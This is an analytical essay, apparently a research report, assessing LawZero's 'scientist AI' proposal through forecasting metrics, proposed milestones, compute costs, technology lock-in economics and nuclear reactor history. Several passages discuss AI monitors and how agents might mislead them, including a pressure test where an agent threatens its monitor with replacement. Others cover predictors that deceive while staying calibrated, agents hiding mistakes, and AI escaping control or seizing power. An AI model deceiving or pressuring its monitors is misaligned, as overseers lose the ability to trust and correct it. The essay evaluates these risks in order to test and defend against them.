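CRPS = average |X − y| − ½ × average |X − X′|

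Here y is the observed value, and X and X′ are forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 20°C and the ensemble's two forecasts were 18°C and 22°C. Both averages are 2, so the score is 2 − ½ × 2 = 1. A single forecast of 18°C scores 2, which is worse. The rule rewards an ensemble for being accurate and for spreading its forecasts only as widely as the uncertainty justifies.

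ECMWF has run its own AI ensemble in daily operations since July 2025. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) tests steering the physics ensemble towards the large-scale patterns in AI forecasts. Over 207 forecasts from October 2025 to May 2026, the combination had a consistently better CRPS than the physics ensemble alone.

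Weather forecasters can check calibration every day by comparing the spread of an ensemble's forecasts with its errors, and its stated chances of rain with how often it rains. Good results at one lead time do not guarantee good results at another. ECMWF's uncorrected temperature forecasts for several weeks ahead did worse than historical averages, according to *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026). A machine-learning correction made them useful. It also tripled the skill score of the rainfall forecasts, but from only 0.023, where 0 is no better than historical averages and 1 is perfect.

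These weather models produce possible futures without weighing theories about why one is more likely than another. Their success shows that neural networks can give useful probabilities for a very complicated system when trained on decades of consistent data.

### From one field to a general system

Scientist AI would have to do without much of what makes these problems manageable:

| | What the model describes | How it scores an answer | When people can check |
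|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule design | Atoms or purchasable parts | A program predicts useful properties | After making and testing the molecule |
| Causal discovery | A fixed list of measured variables | A formula compares each graph with the data | After an experiment that changes one variable |
| Weather forecasting | Temperature, wind and pressure on a grid | Training compares forecasts with past weather | Within days or weeks |
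| Scientist AI | Anything people can put into words | The predictor estimates how well a hypothesis explains the data | Sometimes never |

The case for moving from narrow to general systems is strongest for sampling. Hu and colleagues showed in 2023 that GFlowNet training also works on language models, so the method can handle more than chemical structures and small graphs. These results suggest that a general system could learn to sample well if it had good hypotheses and reliable scores.

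Finding the right variables is harder. To judge whether an agent's plan could harm a hospital, the system might need to account for backups, outside attackers and what nurses do when the computers fail. It has to identify these factors without being given a list, and if it misses one, it could assign a high probability to a wrong answer, as in the example with the unmeasured gene.

Scoring is also likely to be slow. *Generative Molecular Design with Steerable and Granular Synthesizability Control* (2025) notes that GFlowNet studies have scored 100,000 to 300,000 molecules in training, which would be impractical with slow simulations. If scoring one hypothesis took an hour, scoring 100,000 would take a single computer about 11 years, so Scientist AI would need a much faster way to estimate the scores.

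Weather forecasting hints at what happens when a model has to do more of the preparation itself. Most AI weather models start from a complete map of the atmosphere that physics-based software has assembled from scattered observations. The model in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) works directly from observations. Probabilistic training improved its average forecast by 11%, but its CRPS was still 71% worse than that of ECMWF's physics ensemble one day ahead, and 9–17% worse after ten days. The gap may partly reflect differences in the observations each system uses. But contextualizing the written record would be much less orderly than this forecasting task, which had a fixed list of variables and a clear score.

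Weather models also avoid the problem that consequence invariance addresses, because a forecast cannot change the weather. Accurate forecasts are therefore no evidence that this safety rule works in a general system. Nor does following the rule guarantee accuracy, since a predictor that always gives the same answer also satisfies it (Bengio and colleagues, 2026).

The 2025 paper suggests the reverse, using a general, non-agentic scientist AI to generate training examples for a smaller system that knows about only one field. The smaller system could gain some of the larger one's ability to handle unfamiliar cases, and its limited knowledge would make it less dangerous. But this approach cannot provide early benefits, because the general system has to exist first. For the near term, Bengio and colleagues think networks specialized in one field may be enough to help human researchers.

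### Competition from general-purpose agents

Agents have also begun to design molecules and learn from laboratory results. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), they designed aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that attach to a chosen target. Researchers made and tested eight designs individually, and six measurably attached to their targets. The best four were modified versions of known designs, while the other two were newer and attached only weakly, so the agents were better at improving existing designs than at finding new ones.

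Comparing this much higher success rate with SyntheMol-RL's 13 out of 79 means little because the tasks and standards differ. The agents' main advantage is flexibility. The aptamer researchers expect to use the same process for more complex molecules, including proteins, whereas a GFlowNet needs a new set of building steps and a new score for each kind of problem.

Agents could also write the scoring program and run the GFlowNet themselves. The specialized model would then be one of the agents' tools, and agents might get most of the attention and money. This would be good for chemistry but would weaken the claim that science can progress without agents. Specialized models should keep their advantage where data are plentiful and the score is clear. An agent that needs a ten-day weather forecast, for example, would do best to run a weather model.

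### Whether early results would persuade funders to wait

Weather models have the greatest scientific value so far, and causal discovery offers the best evidence for scientist AI's methods of inference. Neither is yet a strong reason for funders to wait for a general system. A government that wants better storm warnings can pay for more weather models, and a drug company can pay for antibiotics whether or not the same method would make a good guardrail.

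A narrow project would do more for scientist AI if it included the step that current models skip. LawZero could work with a laboratory on a system that reads biology papers, chooses its own variables and gives probabilities for untested causal claims. If it gave 100 independent claims a 70% chance each and only 40 were true, it would be badly overconfident, even if its explanations sounded convincing.

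The computing power needed could be modest. Swanson and colleagues trained each of their property predictors in under 80 minutes on a machine with one graphics chip, and their slowest design run took about a week. Processing thousands of papers would take more computing power, but staff would probably be the tighter limit. If five of LawZero's roughly 30 people worked on biology for a year, the organisation would have a sixth less staff time for the guardrail. That is a large sacrifice if dangerous agents are only a year or two away, but a reasonable one if LawZero needs several more years of public funding.

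## Signs that the approach is becoming competitive

Scientist AI will be competitive when it gives more honest answers than an ordinary model at a cost companies would accept. The table lists nine milestones, roughly in the order they could be reached. LawZero's published results had met none of them by December 2026. LawZero has not set its own thresholds, so those in the table are suggestions.

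| Milestone | Measurement | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separating facts from claims | Answers to pairs of related statements | Over 95% of pairs are consistent | Probabilities follow whatever most sources say |
| 2. Small models trained on the same data | Honesty, and the compute needed for equal ability | More honest for at most three times the compute, at every size | No gain in honesty, or a compute penalty that grows with size |
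| 3. Search for dangerous predictors | Attacks on hundreds of separately trained models | None found in 300 | Several found among models with similar training scores |
| 4. Forecasting | Brier score on questions about the future | Better than an ordinary model with the same total compute | No better than an ordinary model plus a program that corrects its probabilities |
| 5. Honesty under pressure | Fall in estimated risk when the context contains a reason to lie | Less than a tenth | Large enough to get harmful actions approved |
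| 6. Unfamiliar data | Loss of accuracy in a field withheld from training | Clearly smaller than for an ordinary model | Just as large, or most answers close to 50% |
| 7. Guardrail accuracy | Harmful actions caught, at equal cost and with equal false stops | Catches a third of what existing monitors miss | Catches only what they already catch |
| 8. Contextualization at scale | Errors among records marked as fact, in a trillion tokens or more | Under 1 in 1,000, with no topic much worse than the rest | Errors cluster in one area, such as claims about AI |
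| 9. Outside use | Results at a laboratory independent of LawZero | Similar gains, or regular use on real agents | The gains disappear |

### The tests LawZero proposes

The design depends on the predictor learning that "X is true" means something different from "someone said X". Bengio and colleagues suggest testing this with minimal pairs, statements that differ in only one respect. "The Earth is flat" should get a probability near 0, and "the Flat Earth Society wrote that the Earth is flat" a probability near 1. Paraphrases and translations should get the same probability as the original. A statement can't be more probable than one it implies, so "a nurse deleted the records" must not get a higher probability than "someone deleted the records".

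Consistency tests need no answer key, so researchers can use them on questions that nobody can settle, such as whether an agent is hiding a mistake. Suppose the predictor gives 0.6 to "the agent is hiding a mistake" and 0.5 to "the agent is not hiding a mistake". If a bet on each statement paid US$1 when the statement was true, someone who bought both bets at US$0.60 and US$0.50 would pay US$1.10 and get back exactly US$1. The certain loss of 10 cents measures the inconsistency. But a predictor could pass this test by giving 0.5 to both statements regardless of the evidence, so researchers also need tests of accuracy.

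Bengio and colleagues also describe how to refute their safety claim. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points and group them by training score. Red teams, people who try to make a system fail, would then search each group for dangerous predictors. Finding many in one group would mean either that dangerous predictors are more common than the argument assumes or that training favours them.

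Finding no dangerous models would prove much less. If red teams examined 300 models and found none, as many as 1% of such models could still be dangerous. At the prices used earlier, a model with 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens costs about US$2.50 in computing, so 300 would cost less than US$1,000. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million models, US$7.5 million, and red teams that never missed a dangerous model. Even then, the result would apply only to very small models.

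R, the share of dangerous predictors before training, is harder to measure. Almost no untrained network scores well enough to belong in the relevant groups, so researchers can't estimate R by generating random networks and counting the dangerous ones. The July paper suggests borrowing methods physicists use to estimate how common rare states are.

### Comparing small models

In LawZero's planned comparison, its small models differ from open-weight models of the same size in both data format and training objective. A third model, trained on contextualized text with the ordinary objective, would separate the two effects. If it were as honest as the full design, LawZero could drop the new objective, which is probably the more expensive change.

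LawZero could also train the ordinary models itself, since it has already found that most open-weight models seem to have been trained too closely to the benchmarks. Training five sizes of model, from 0.5 to 8 billion weights, on 20 tokens per weight would cost about US$21,000 for each version. Training three versions three times each would cost about US$190,000, not including the extra computation for rewriting data and sampling explanations. That extra computation has to count towards scientist AI's total, or the comparison will make scientist AI look more efficient than it is.

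The most useful result would be the compute penalty, meaning how many times as much computation scientist AI needs to match an ordinary model's ability. Suppose one method always has a penalty of 3, while for another

penalty = 2 × (C / 10²²)^0.25

where C is the ordinary model's training computation. At 10²² operations, about the largest of the five sizes, the second method looks better. At 10²⁷ operations, which would cost about US$2 billion at the same prices, its penalty is 36. Matching an ordinary model of that cost would take about US$6 billion with the first method and more than US$70 billion with the second.

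A rich company can make up for a constant compute penalty by spending more. If its training compute grows fivefold each year, needing three times as much compute for the same capability puts it about eight months behind. If the penalty kept growing, a company that spent as much as its rivals would fall further behind every year.

Testing a single small model could therefore be very misleading. At the smallest of the five sizes, the second method has a penalty of 0.5, so it would look twice as efficient as ordinary training. The problem would become visible only as the penalty rose to 2 across the five sizes. If the exponent were 0.1 instead of 0.25, the penalty would rise only 1.7-fold across those sizes, and measurement errors of 30% could hide that rise completely. The penalty would then rise another 3.2-fold by 10²⁷ operations. Tests at this scale can rule out a disastrous trend but could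 miss one that makes the final model require several times more compute.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he hopes to see deceptive behaviour in fine-tuned models keep declining as fine-tuning continues. If it fell quickly and then levelled off, the model might have learned little more than a new way of answering.

### Whether scientist AI could be more capable

Bengio expects the penalty to be below 1, meaning that scientist AI would be more capable than an ordinary model with the same data and compute. He gave 80,000 Hours two main reasons. First, scientist AI's arguments would have to break down into steps, like a mathematical proof, while an ordinary model can write convincing nonsense that passes the tests used in training. Second, scientist AI would learn causes, which stay the same when circumstances change. For example, a model that has learned that hot weather increases both ice cream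 sales and drownings won't predict more drownings when a winter discount boosts sales, but a model that has only learned that the two rise together will.

Wiblin doubted this because companies were not investing in the idea. Bengio blamed competition and said that they had not yet understood it.

The lack of investment is weak evidence that the approach would fail, because a company can reasonably ignore an idea that has no experiments behind it. But the mathematics has been public since July 2026, so misunderstanding becomes a less convincing explanation for it as time passes.

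A more serious doubt comes from another exchange in the 80,000 Hours interview. Wiblin guessed that current models already represent the truth internally, because it helps them predict text, and then distort it in their answers. Bengio agreed completely. If they are right, ordinary training already provides much of the knowledge and scientist AI would mainly make it easier to access, so it could be much more honest than current models without being much more capable.

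### Performance on unfamiliar data

If Bengio's argument about causes is right, scientist AI will do especially well on data unlike its training data. It also has to answer factual questions in fields where its training data contains almost nothing but claims. Wiblin told 80,000 Hours listeners that he could imagine a model trained on facts from the hard sciences generalising well to psychology, or "completely falling apart". Bengio replied that if the model failed, it would give uncertain answers, with probabilities far from 0 and 1.

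Researchers could check this in medicine, where they do have reliable answers. They could remove every direct medical measurement from the training data, leave in what people have written about medicine, and then ask the predictor about the results of withheld clinical trials. Confident wrong answers would contradict Bengio's reply. Answers close to 50% would support it, but a guardrail that gave such answers to every question would block nearly every action or be ignored.

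Researchers should train an ordinary model on the same reduced data and give it the same test. If both models lost the same amount of accuracy, the causal training would have no visible benefit.

### Forecasting and the Brier score

Forecasting is the easiest way to compare scientist AI with its rivals, because events eventually show who was right. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared error of the stated probabilities, where lower is better. Suppose seven of ten claims are true. A predictor that answers 0.9 each time scores

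[7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 3 × (0 − 0.9)²] / 10 = 0.25

and one that answers 0.7 each time scores

[7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 3 × (0 − 0.7)²] / 10 = 0.21

Always answering 0.5 also scores 0.25, so here overconfidence cancels all the benefit of knowing that most of the claims are true. The predictor that answers 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but gives true and false claims the same probability. One that gave 0.9 to the true claims and 0.1 to the false ones would score 0.01. The Brier score is a better test than calibration alone because it also measures how well a predictor separates true claims from false ones.

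ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests language models on events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in their training data. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) and 0.101 for the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026 if the trend continued. Those scores are more than a year old, and developers have since released much stronger models. A frontier-scale predictor may therefore have to beat language models that forecast as well as superforecasters.

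Detecting a small difference in accuracy between two forecasters requires many questions. If their scores on a single question typically differ by 0.15, it takes about 225 questions to distinguish an average gap of 0.02 from chance.

Consequence invariance also puts LawZero at a disadvantage, because LawZero would have to pick one version of its model using past data, while a rival can enter several and keep the one that forecasts best.

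### Why calibration does not rule out goals

A predictor could give deceptive estimates rarely enough to keep an excellent record. Suppose it gives 200,000 actions a 1% chance of causing harm, and about 2,000 of them do, as predicted. If it also gave 1% to 40 actions almost certain to cause harm, the number of harmful actions would rise to about 2,040. Chance alone often produces a difference that large, but those 40 actions could be the ones that matter.

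Bengio and colleagues therefore want a separate measure, which they call epistemic caution, for confident errors. With the threshold set at 2%, for example, the predictor fails on a question if it estimates the risk at below 1% when the exact posterior is above 2%. Researchers can compute the exact posterior only for small problems, so they would have to start with those.

A predictor could also pursue a goal without ever being wrong. Bengio gave 80,000 Hours the example of an AI so trusted that people vote for whichever candidate it predicts will win. Either forecast would come true, so a predictor that favored one candidate could decide the election and still have a perfect Brier score.

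Simplified versions of this situation would be a useful test. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding cases to the training data in which a forecast affects the outcome, and researchers could keep some for testing. If two outcomes are equally easy to bring about, the predictor should not consistently favour one. But a predictor that recognised the test could still behave differently in use. The July paper concedes that consequence invariance is hard to certify from a system's answers, so outsiders would also need to inspect the training code and the rule for choosing between versions.

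### Honesty under pressure

In 2025, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues introduced MASK, a benchmark that separates lying from being mistaken. It compares a model's answer to a neutral question, used to measure its belief, with its answer when it has a reason to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

A similar test for a guardrail would have it estimate the risk of the same action twice, the second time with an added sentence such as "The company will replace this monitor if it blocks the deletion". The sentence does not make the deletion safer, so the estimate should not fall. The estimate may reasonably rise if the agent wrote the sentence, since an agent that threatens its monitor may have something to hide.

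The limit in the table is a tenth of the estimate because even one percentage point would be too much. In the earlier hospital example, deleting the backups had a 1.9% chance of losing patients' records, and the guardrail blocked anything above 1%. If the estimate had been one point lower, the guardrail would have allowed the deletion.

### Comparing the guardrail with existing monitors

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that companies use two kinds of monitor: a small network trained to recognise harm, which a smarter agent may learn to get around, and a full language model, which may itself be dishonest. Wiblin understood that Anthropic had chosen Claude Mythos to monitor itself because it did this better than other models. The scientist AI guardrail should therefore compete with the strongest monitor a company has, including the agent's own model.

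A guardrail should be compared with an existing monitor at the same rate of false stops. A guardrail that catches 95% of harmful actions and stops 1% of harmless ones may not be better than a monitor that catches 90% and stops 0.1%, because the guardrail might catch only 80% if its threshold were adjusted to stop 0.1% of harmless actions. Both should also use the same amount of compute, since the monitor might improve if it could evaluate each action several times.

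A guardrail that does worse overall can still add protection by catching what the other monitor misses, so the test should also count those catches. If the guardrail caught 33 of 100 misses, it would probably catch between about a quarter and two-fifths of such misses in similar cases, allowing for chance. The test should include actions in which an agent tries to mislead its monitor, because LawZero claims its greatest advantage there.

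### Contextualizing a whole corpus

No algorithm for contextualization exists yet, so the first step toward this milestone is a working program. The most dangerous mistake it could make is marking a false claim as fact. If only 1% of records are marked as fact, reviewers need to sample only that 1% to look for this mistake. If they checked 3,000 of these records at random and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are wrong. They would need a separate sample for each sensitive topic, including AI.

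Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he was "pretty sure" a small percentage of errors would make little difference. LawZero could test this by training three small models: one on clean data, one on data with false facts scattered at random, and one on data with the same number of false facts, all about a single topic. If the third model became unreliable on that topic, the overall error rate would be a poor measure of data quality.

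### Replication by an outside laboratory

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that people want to feel good about their work, "including me", and that this biases them, which is a good reason for outside replication. When he launched LawZero, he said it would build on open-source models, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Other researchers could therefore repeat its fine-tuning experiments with little work if it published its data and code. Repeating the small-model comparison would take more work but would test the full design.

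If a company used the guardrail, that would be stronger evidence of demand, though not necessarily of accuracy. The company might install it for publicity and apply it to very few actions. Continued use after a trial, on agents that do important work, would be much more convincing.

### The position in December 2026

As of late November, LawZero's list of publications contained the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview and the experiment on whether language models notice disturbances to their activations. Neither these publications nor the July paper reports training a scientist AI. LawZero has started fine-tuning existing models but has not published the results.

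Lack of computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The first tests need little of it, and in July LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. For models built to the full design, the missing contextualization algorithm is a more likely obstacle.

The first public evidence may come in 2027, when, according to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products, beginning with a guardrail. If LawZero adapts the guardrail from an existing model, it could reach the milestones for forecasting, pressure and guardrail accuracy before the earlier ones. The product would then be useful, but the full design would remain untested. A demonstration would count towards the guardrail milestone only if LawZero published the guardrail's catch rate and false stops alongside those of a strong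 existing monitor.

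## How entrenched agents could keep out a safer design

Even if scientist AI passes these tests, companies may not adopt it, because by then they may have spent years building their software, jobs and budgets around agents. Economists use the term lock-in for cases where a technology persists because earlier adoption made switching costly, even if a rival would be better. Companies change AI models so often that lock-in to any one model looks unlikely. They are more likely to be locked in to the way developers train agents and to the practice of handing work over to them.

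### Arthur's model of lock-in

The economist Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled buyers who choose between two technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Each buyer compares

value = own merit + benefit per earlier adopter × number of earlier adopters

The benefit grows because earlier users find faults, write add-ons and train staff whom others can hire. Suppose agents have a merit of 10, scientist AI has a merit of 14, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1. If 100 companies already use agents and none uses scientist AI, the next company compares

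agents: 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20

scientist AI: 14 + 0.1 × 0 = 14

Each company that chooses agents makes them more attractive to the next. Once agents lead by 40 adopters, the extra benefit of 4 from that lead cancels scientist AI's advantage in merit. Beyond that point, every newcomer chooses agents, although each company would have been better off by 4 if all of them had started with scientist AI.

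In Arthur's basic version, buyers have different tastes and arrive in random order, so chance can decide which technology wins. *Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of this research, gives an example in which half the buyers value one technology at 10 and the other at 8, and the other half value them the reverse. Whichever technology first leads by more than 20 adopters takes the rest of the market. Scientist AI would not start with an even chance, because agents are already in use. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the work, describes a more common case. People adopt a technology that suits current conditions, and by the time conditions change, their equipment and habits depend on it. Agents would fit this description if they were a sensible choice while weak but a bad one once they became dangerous.

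Small subsidies have no effect once a technology is locked in. With agents 100 adopters ahead, a subsidy for scientist AI has to exceed 6 before anyone chooses it. The subsidy can shrink as scientist AI gains adopters, so overcoming the lead by paying each of 60 newcomers just enough to choose it would cost about 180 in total. If agents were 200 adopters ahead, it would take 160 newcomers and cost about 1,290, roughly seven times as much.

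Lock-in also requires agents to keep gaining value as more companies adopt them. If their value stopped rising after the first 30 adopters, it would never exceed 13, and newcomers would choose scientist AI however many companies used agents.

### Whether harmful lock-in is rare

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis argue that markets usually escape lock-in when the gain from switching is large. They count lock-in as a market failure only if someone knew, or could have learned, of a better option that was worth the cost of switching. They argue that such cases should be rare because a large unclaimed gain gives someone a chance to profit. The owner of the better technology can sell it below cost to early adopters and earn the money back later.

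Arthur assumes that each buyer chooses once and keeps the choice. Suppose instead that the 100 companies in the example above can switch at any time, and that each one's benefit depends on how many currently use the same technology. If all of them moved to scientist AI, they would gain 400 in total. A supplier would have to pay only the first 30 to switch, since each switch takes one user from agents and adds one to scientist AI. That would cost about 90, plus whatever those companies spend on retraining staff and testing software. But if switching cost every company more than 4, Liebowitz and Margolis would call staying with agents efficient.

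They also dispute the best-known historical example, the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued that it beat better layouts because typists learned it first. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that it was worse than its main rival, and Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, also call its supposed inferiority a misconception. Puffert cites an ergonomics expert who puts the disadvantage at about 10%, which may be too little to justify retraining everyone. A head start also did not protect Sony's Betamax video format. It had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS overtook it within months by offering longer recordings.

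David (1999) replied in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* that the critics' reasoning is circular, because it assumes that markets would correct any serious failure and then concludes that no serious failure exists. He also objected that they expect others to prove that lock-in does great harm but don't expect to have to prove that it does little. Puffert adds that buyers may commit to a technology before anyone knows which is better, and that the people who could make a change may not be the ones who would gain from it. He considers Britain's small coal wagons a strong case of lock-in, because they stayed in use for decades after larger ones would have cut railway operating costs by more than half.

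The most important of these replies for scientist AI is that the gains may go to other people. Much of its advantage would be a lower risk to the public, which a company has little reason to pay for. Suppose the whole advantage of 4 is lower risk, and a company that adopts scientist AI receives only 1. The company then values scientist AI at 11, and agents with a lead of just over 10 adopters can keep it out. If scientist AI were also less useful, so that a company valued it at only 9, nobody would buy it even if agents had no users. That would be the same problem as pollution, and a temporary subsidy would not solve it. Companies would have to bear more of the cost of the risk, through legal liability or regulation.

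Liebowitz and Margolis would have a stronger case if Bengio is right that scientist AI will be more capable than ordinary models, because companies would then gain directly from switching. But their argument also depends on someone knowing that scientist AI will be more capable and having the money to act on it. Nobody knows this yet, and LawZero, as a non-profit, cannot promise investors a share of later profits, so governments and donors would have to pay for the early losses.

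### What could entrench agents

Agents already benefit from shared software, and they become more useful as more tools support it. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to files, databases and other programs, and OpenAI and Google announced support for it the following spring. The standard works with models from different companies, so an agent built from scientist AI could use the same tools. A predictor that only gives probabilities would gain much less.

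Companies also reorganise their work around agents. Developers at the software company that He and colleagues studied took nine months to roughly double their output after they started using AI, which suggests that a large part of the effort went into learning new habits. In METR's second experiment, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. If companies also stop hiring people who can do the work themselves, going back will become harder every year.

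Hardware is a weaker source of lock-in, because the chips that train agents can also train scientist AI. Training material is more of a problem. Developers build simulated offices, websites and programming projects in which agents practise tasks and earn rewards. In September 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than US$1 billion on these environments over the following year. If developers switched to scientist AI, the environments would be useful only as a source of records, so the investment would lose part of its value. Researchers' skills are another source of lock-in, because far more people know how to improve agents with reinforcement learning than have tried to build a contextualizer.

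Investors' money puts AI companies under pressure to keep selling AI that does people's work. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest US$500 billion in American data centres over four years. The data centres could also run scientist AI, but investors expect a return, and a company that replaced its agents with AI that only gives cautious advice might not earn one.

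Some of that money goes into politics. Leading the Future, a group that campaigns against strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than US$100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Such groups could block the regulation or liability that would give companies a reason to switch to a safer design. But the industry is divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave US$20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

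### How often companies change models

Companies don't seem to be locked in to particular models, because the leading model now changes often. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for even a third as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and the typical leader lasted about seven weeks.

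Programmers can also switch models easily. Google and several other developers accept requests in OpenAI's format, so trying a different model can mean changing only a few lines of code. A company still has to repeat its tests and rewrite instructions tuned to the old model, but it also does this work whenever its usual supplier releases a new version. Companies that use AI can reconsider their choice every few months, unlike buyers in Arthur's model, who can never switch.

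These figures are limited evidence because the index measures ability rather than how many people use a model, and some of the 17 changes may have been a company overtaking itself. Developers also trained the new leaders in much the same way as the old ones, so the turnover is no evidence that a model built very differently would spread as easily.

AI developers can change their training quickly when a new method gives better results and customers can use the product in the same way. The best evidence for this is the spread of reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI released the first widely used one, a preview of o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, the following January, and other leading developers soon had their own. Scientist AI would demand a larger change, since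 developers would have to rewrite their training data and give up rewarding models for results, the source of much of their recent progress.

Rapid turnover would also make it hard for scientist AI to stay competitive. If it matched the best model at release, it would typically fall behind within two months. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average, so customers would soon have free alternatives too. LawZero or its partners would have to keep releasing improved versions, so a company willing to keep paying for them would be more valuable than one successful demonstration.

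### Lock-in to a model, a method or a way of working

The evidence points in different directions because companies can depend on AI in several ways. The table compares them.

| Lock-in to | What switching requires | Strength in 2026 | What it could keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular model | New instructions and tests | Weak | Any replacement, but only briefly |
| A training method | New data, new skills and an end to rewards for results | Moderate, but weaker if scientist AI proves more capable | The frontier-scale predictor and the safe agent |
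| Delegating work to agents | People take back tasks or approve each step | Growing | A predictor that cannot act |

A guardrail mostly avoids all these obstacles because companies can keep their agents. If developers adapt it from an existing model, they can keep their training method too. This is another reason to expect a guardrail to reach customers first.

Companies could keep delegating tasks if they adopted a scientist AI that can run as an agent. Bengio and colleagues would put its agency in program code that people can inspect, but to a customer it could look much like any other agent. A company would give it the same tasks through the same software and avoid most of the cost of reorganising its work.

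The disadvantage is that the safe agent may take one to three years longer than the predictor alone. During that time, developers would keep improving the rival training method and the tools built for it. LawZero would therefore be exchanging people's reliance on agents, an obstacle it probably cannot remove, for a larger technical obstacle. That exchange seems reasonable if the extra wait is one year, but much less attractive if it is three years and dangerous agents are already in use.

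### What a late system could still do

How much a late scientist AI would help depends on whether the danger is spread over years or comes all at once. Suppose dangerous agents carry a 2% chance each year of a catastrophe from which humanity cannot recover. The total risk over 20 years is about 33%. If scientist AI removed the danger after five years, the risk would be about 10%. If it took ten years, the risk would be about 18%, so it would still prevent almost half of the total. But if the first sufficiently capable agent escaped control within weeks, a scientist AI that arrived years later would prevent none of it.

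These figures assume that everyone switches. If developers who refused to switch accounted for a quarter of the danger, the risk with a ten-year delay would be about 22% instead of 18%. A late scientist AI would reduce the risk more if governments could require its use, or if it were good enough for most developers to want it.

The easiest way to introduce scientist AI would be to replace the models inside existing products. A hospital could keep the software, permissions and backups it uses with its current agent, and change only the system that decides what to do. Companies already test new models every few months, so scientist AI would have many chances to be adopted. Each replacement would help even if the others took years, but it would do nothing about agents already out of human control.

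Even if a predictor arrived late, companies that kept their agents could use it to check them. *AI Safety* describes such a check before an agent installs a software patch. The predictor could also search old records for signs that an agent had hidden a mistake or weakened a security system. Like an early guardrail, it would have to keep up with the agents it was checking.

A serious accident could give scientist AI its best chance of adoption. In the example with 100 earlier adopters, agents are worth 20 to the next company and scientist AI is worth 14. If an accident reduced the merit of agents from 10 to 3, their value would fall to 13 and newcomers would switch without any subsidy. With 200 earlier adopters, agents would still be worth 23 after the same accident, and newcomers would keep choosing them. Waiting for an accident is therefore a poor plan if agents are spreading quickly.

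However, accidents and political upheavals interrupt lock-in. David points out that keyboards and railway gauges have been unusually stable, and that most technologies face more frequent disruption, some of it from outside the economy. To take advantage of such a disruption, LawZero would need a trained system, published test results and up-to-date data. If a government wanted new rules within a year and scientist AI needed three more years, the rules would probably require better monitoring of ordinary agents instead. Companies would then invest in meeting those rules, which could make a later switch to scientist AI harder.

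### When it would be too late

If AI systems had already escaped human control and could stop people from replacing them, scientist AI would arrive too late ever to be used, however good it was. A small group that had used agents to seize lasting power could block it just as effectively.

Scientist AI could still help if it arrived after one of the other thresholds had been crossed. After a severe cyberattack, people can rebuild their computers and use scientist AI as a guardrail to make the next attack less likely. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people before scientist AI was ready, but scientist AI could still help prevent another. Automated AI research would not by itself make scientist AI useless, but it could lead to loss of control within months, and by then LawZero might depend on AI tools that it had no good way to check.

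Open-weight models could cause a more limited but permanent loss. If they stay four months behind the best closed models, dangerous abilities would become available to anyone soon after the first company developed them. People could keep their copies and remove any guardrails, even after every company had switched to scientist AI. Scientist AI could then help defend against those agents but could no longer replace them.

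## Safer designs that arrived late in nuclear power, software, refrigeration and railways

Safer designs have displaced established ones in several industries, usually because they worked with existing equipment or because the law required them. Nuclear power is the best-known case where neither condition held. About five in six of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, a type the US Navy developed for submarines. This history is a warning for LawZero, although the evidence that the rival reactors were safer is weaker than critics of light-water reactors suggest.

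### How the Navy's reactor won

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to cool the fuel and to slow neutrons so that the nuclear reaction continues. Rival designs in the 1950s used gas, liquid sodium, molten salt or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate civilian power.

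*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) attributes the success of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy's early choice and heavy spending. A submarine needs a compact reactor, and naval engineers already understood water under pressure. USS Nautilus first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. The Navy tried liquid sodium in a second submarine, USS Seawolf, but replaced that reactor with a light-water one after its steam system leaked. The Navy's reasons were good ones for a submarine, but they had little to do with what would be safest in a power station near a city.

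In 1953 the US government wanted a civilian reactor quickly, partly for Cold War prestige, and gave the job to Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme. His team adapted a reactor designed for an aircraft carrier. The plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, started up in December 1957 and produced 60 MW of electricity. Its power cost roughly ten times as much as power from coal, but the plant gave American companies experience that no rival design could offer.

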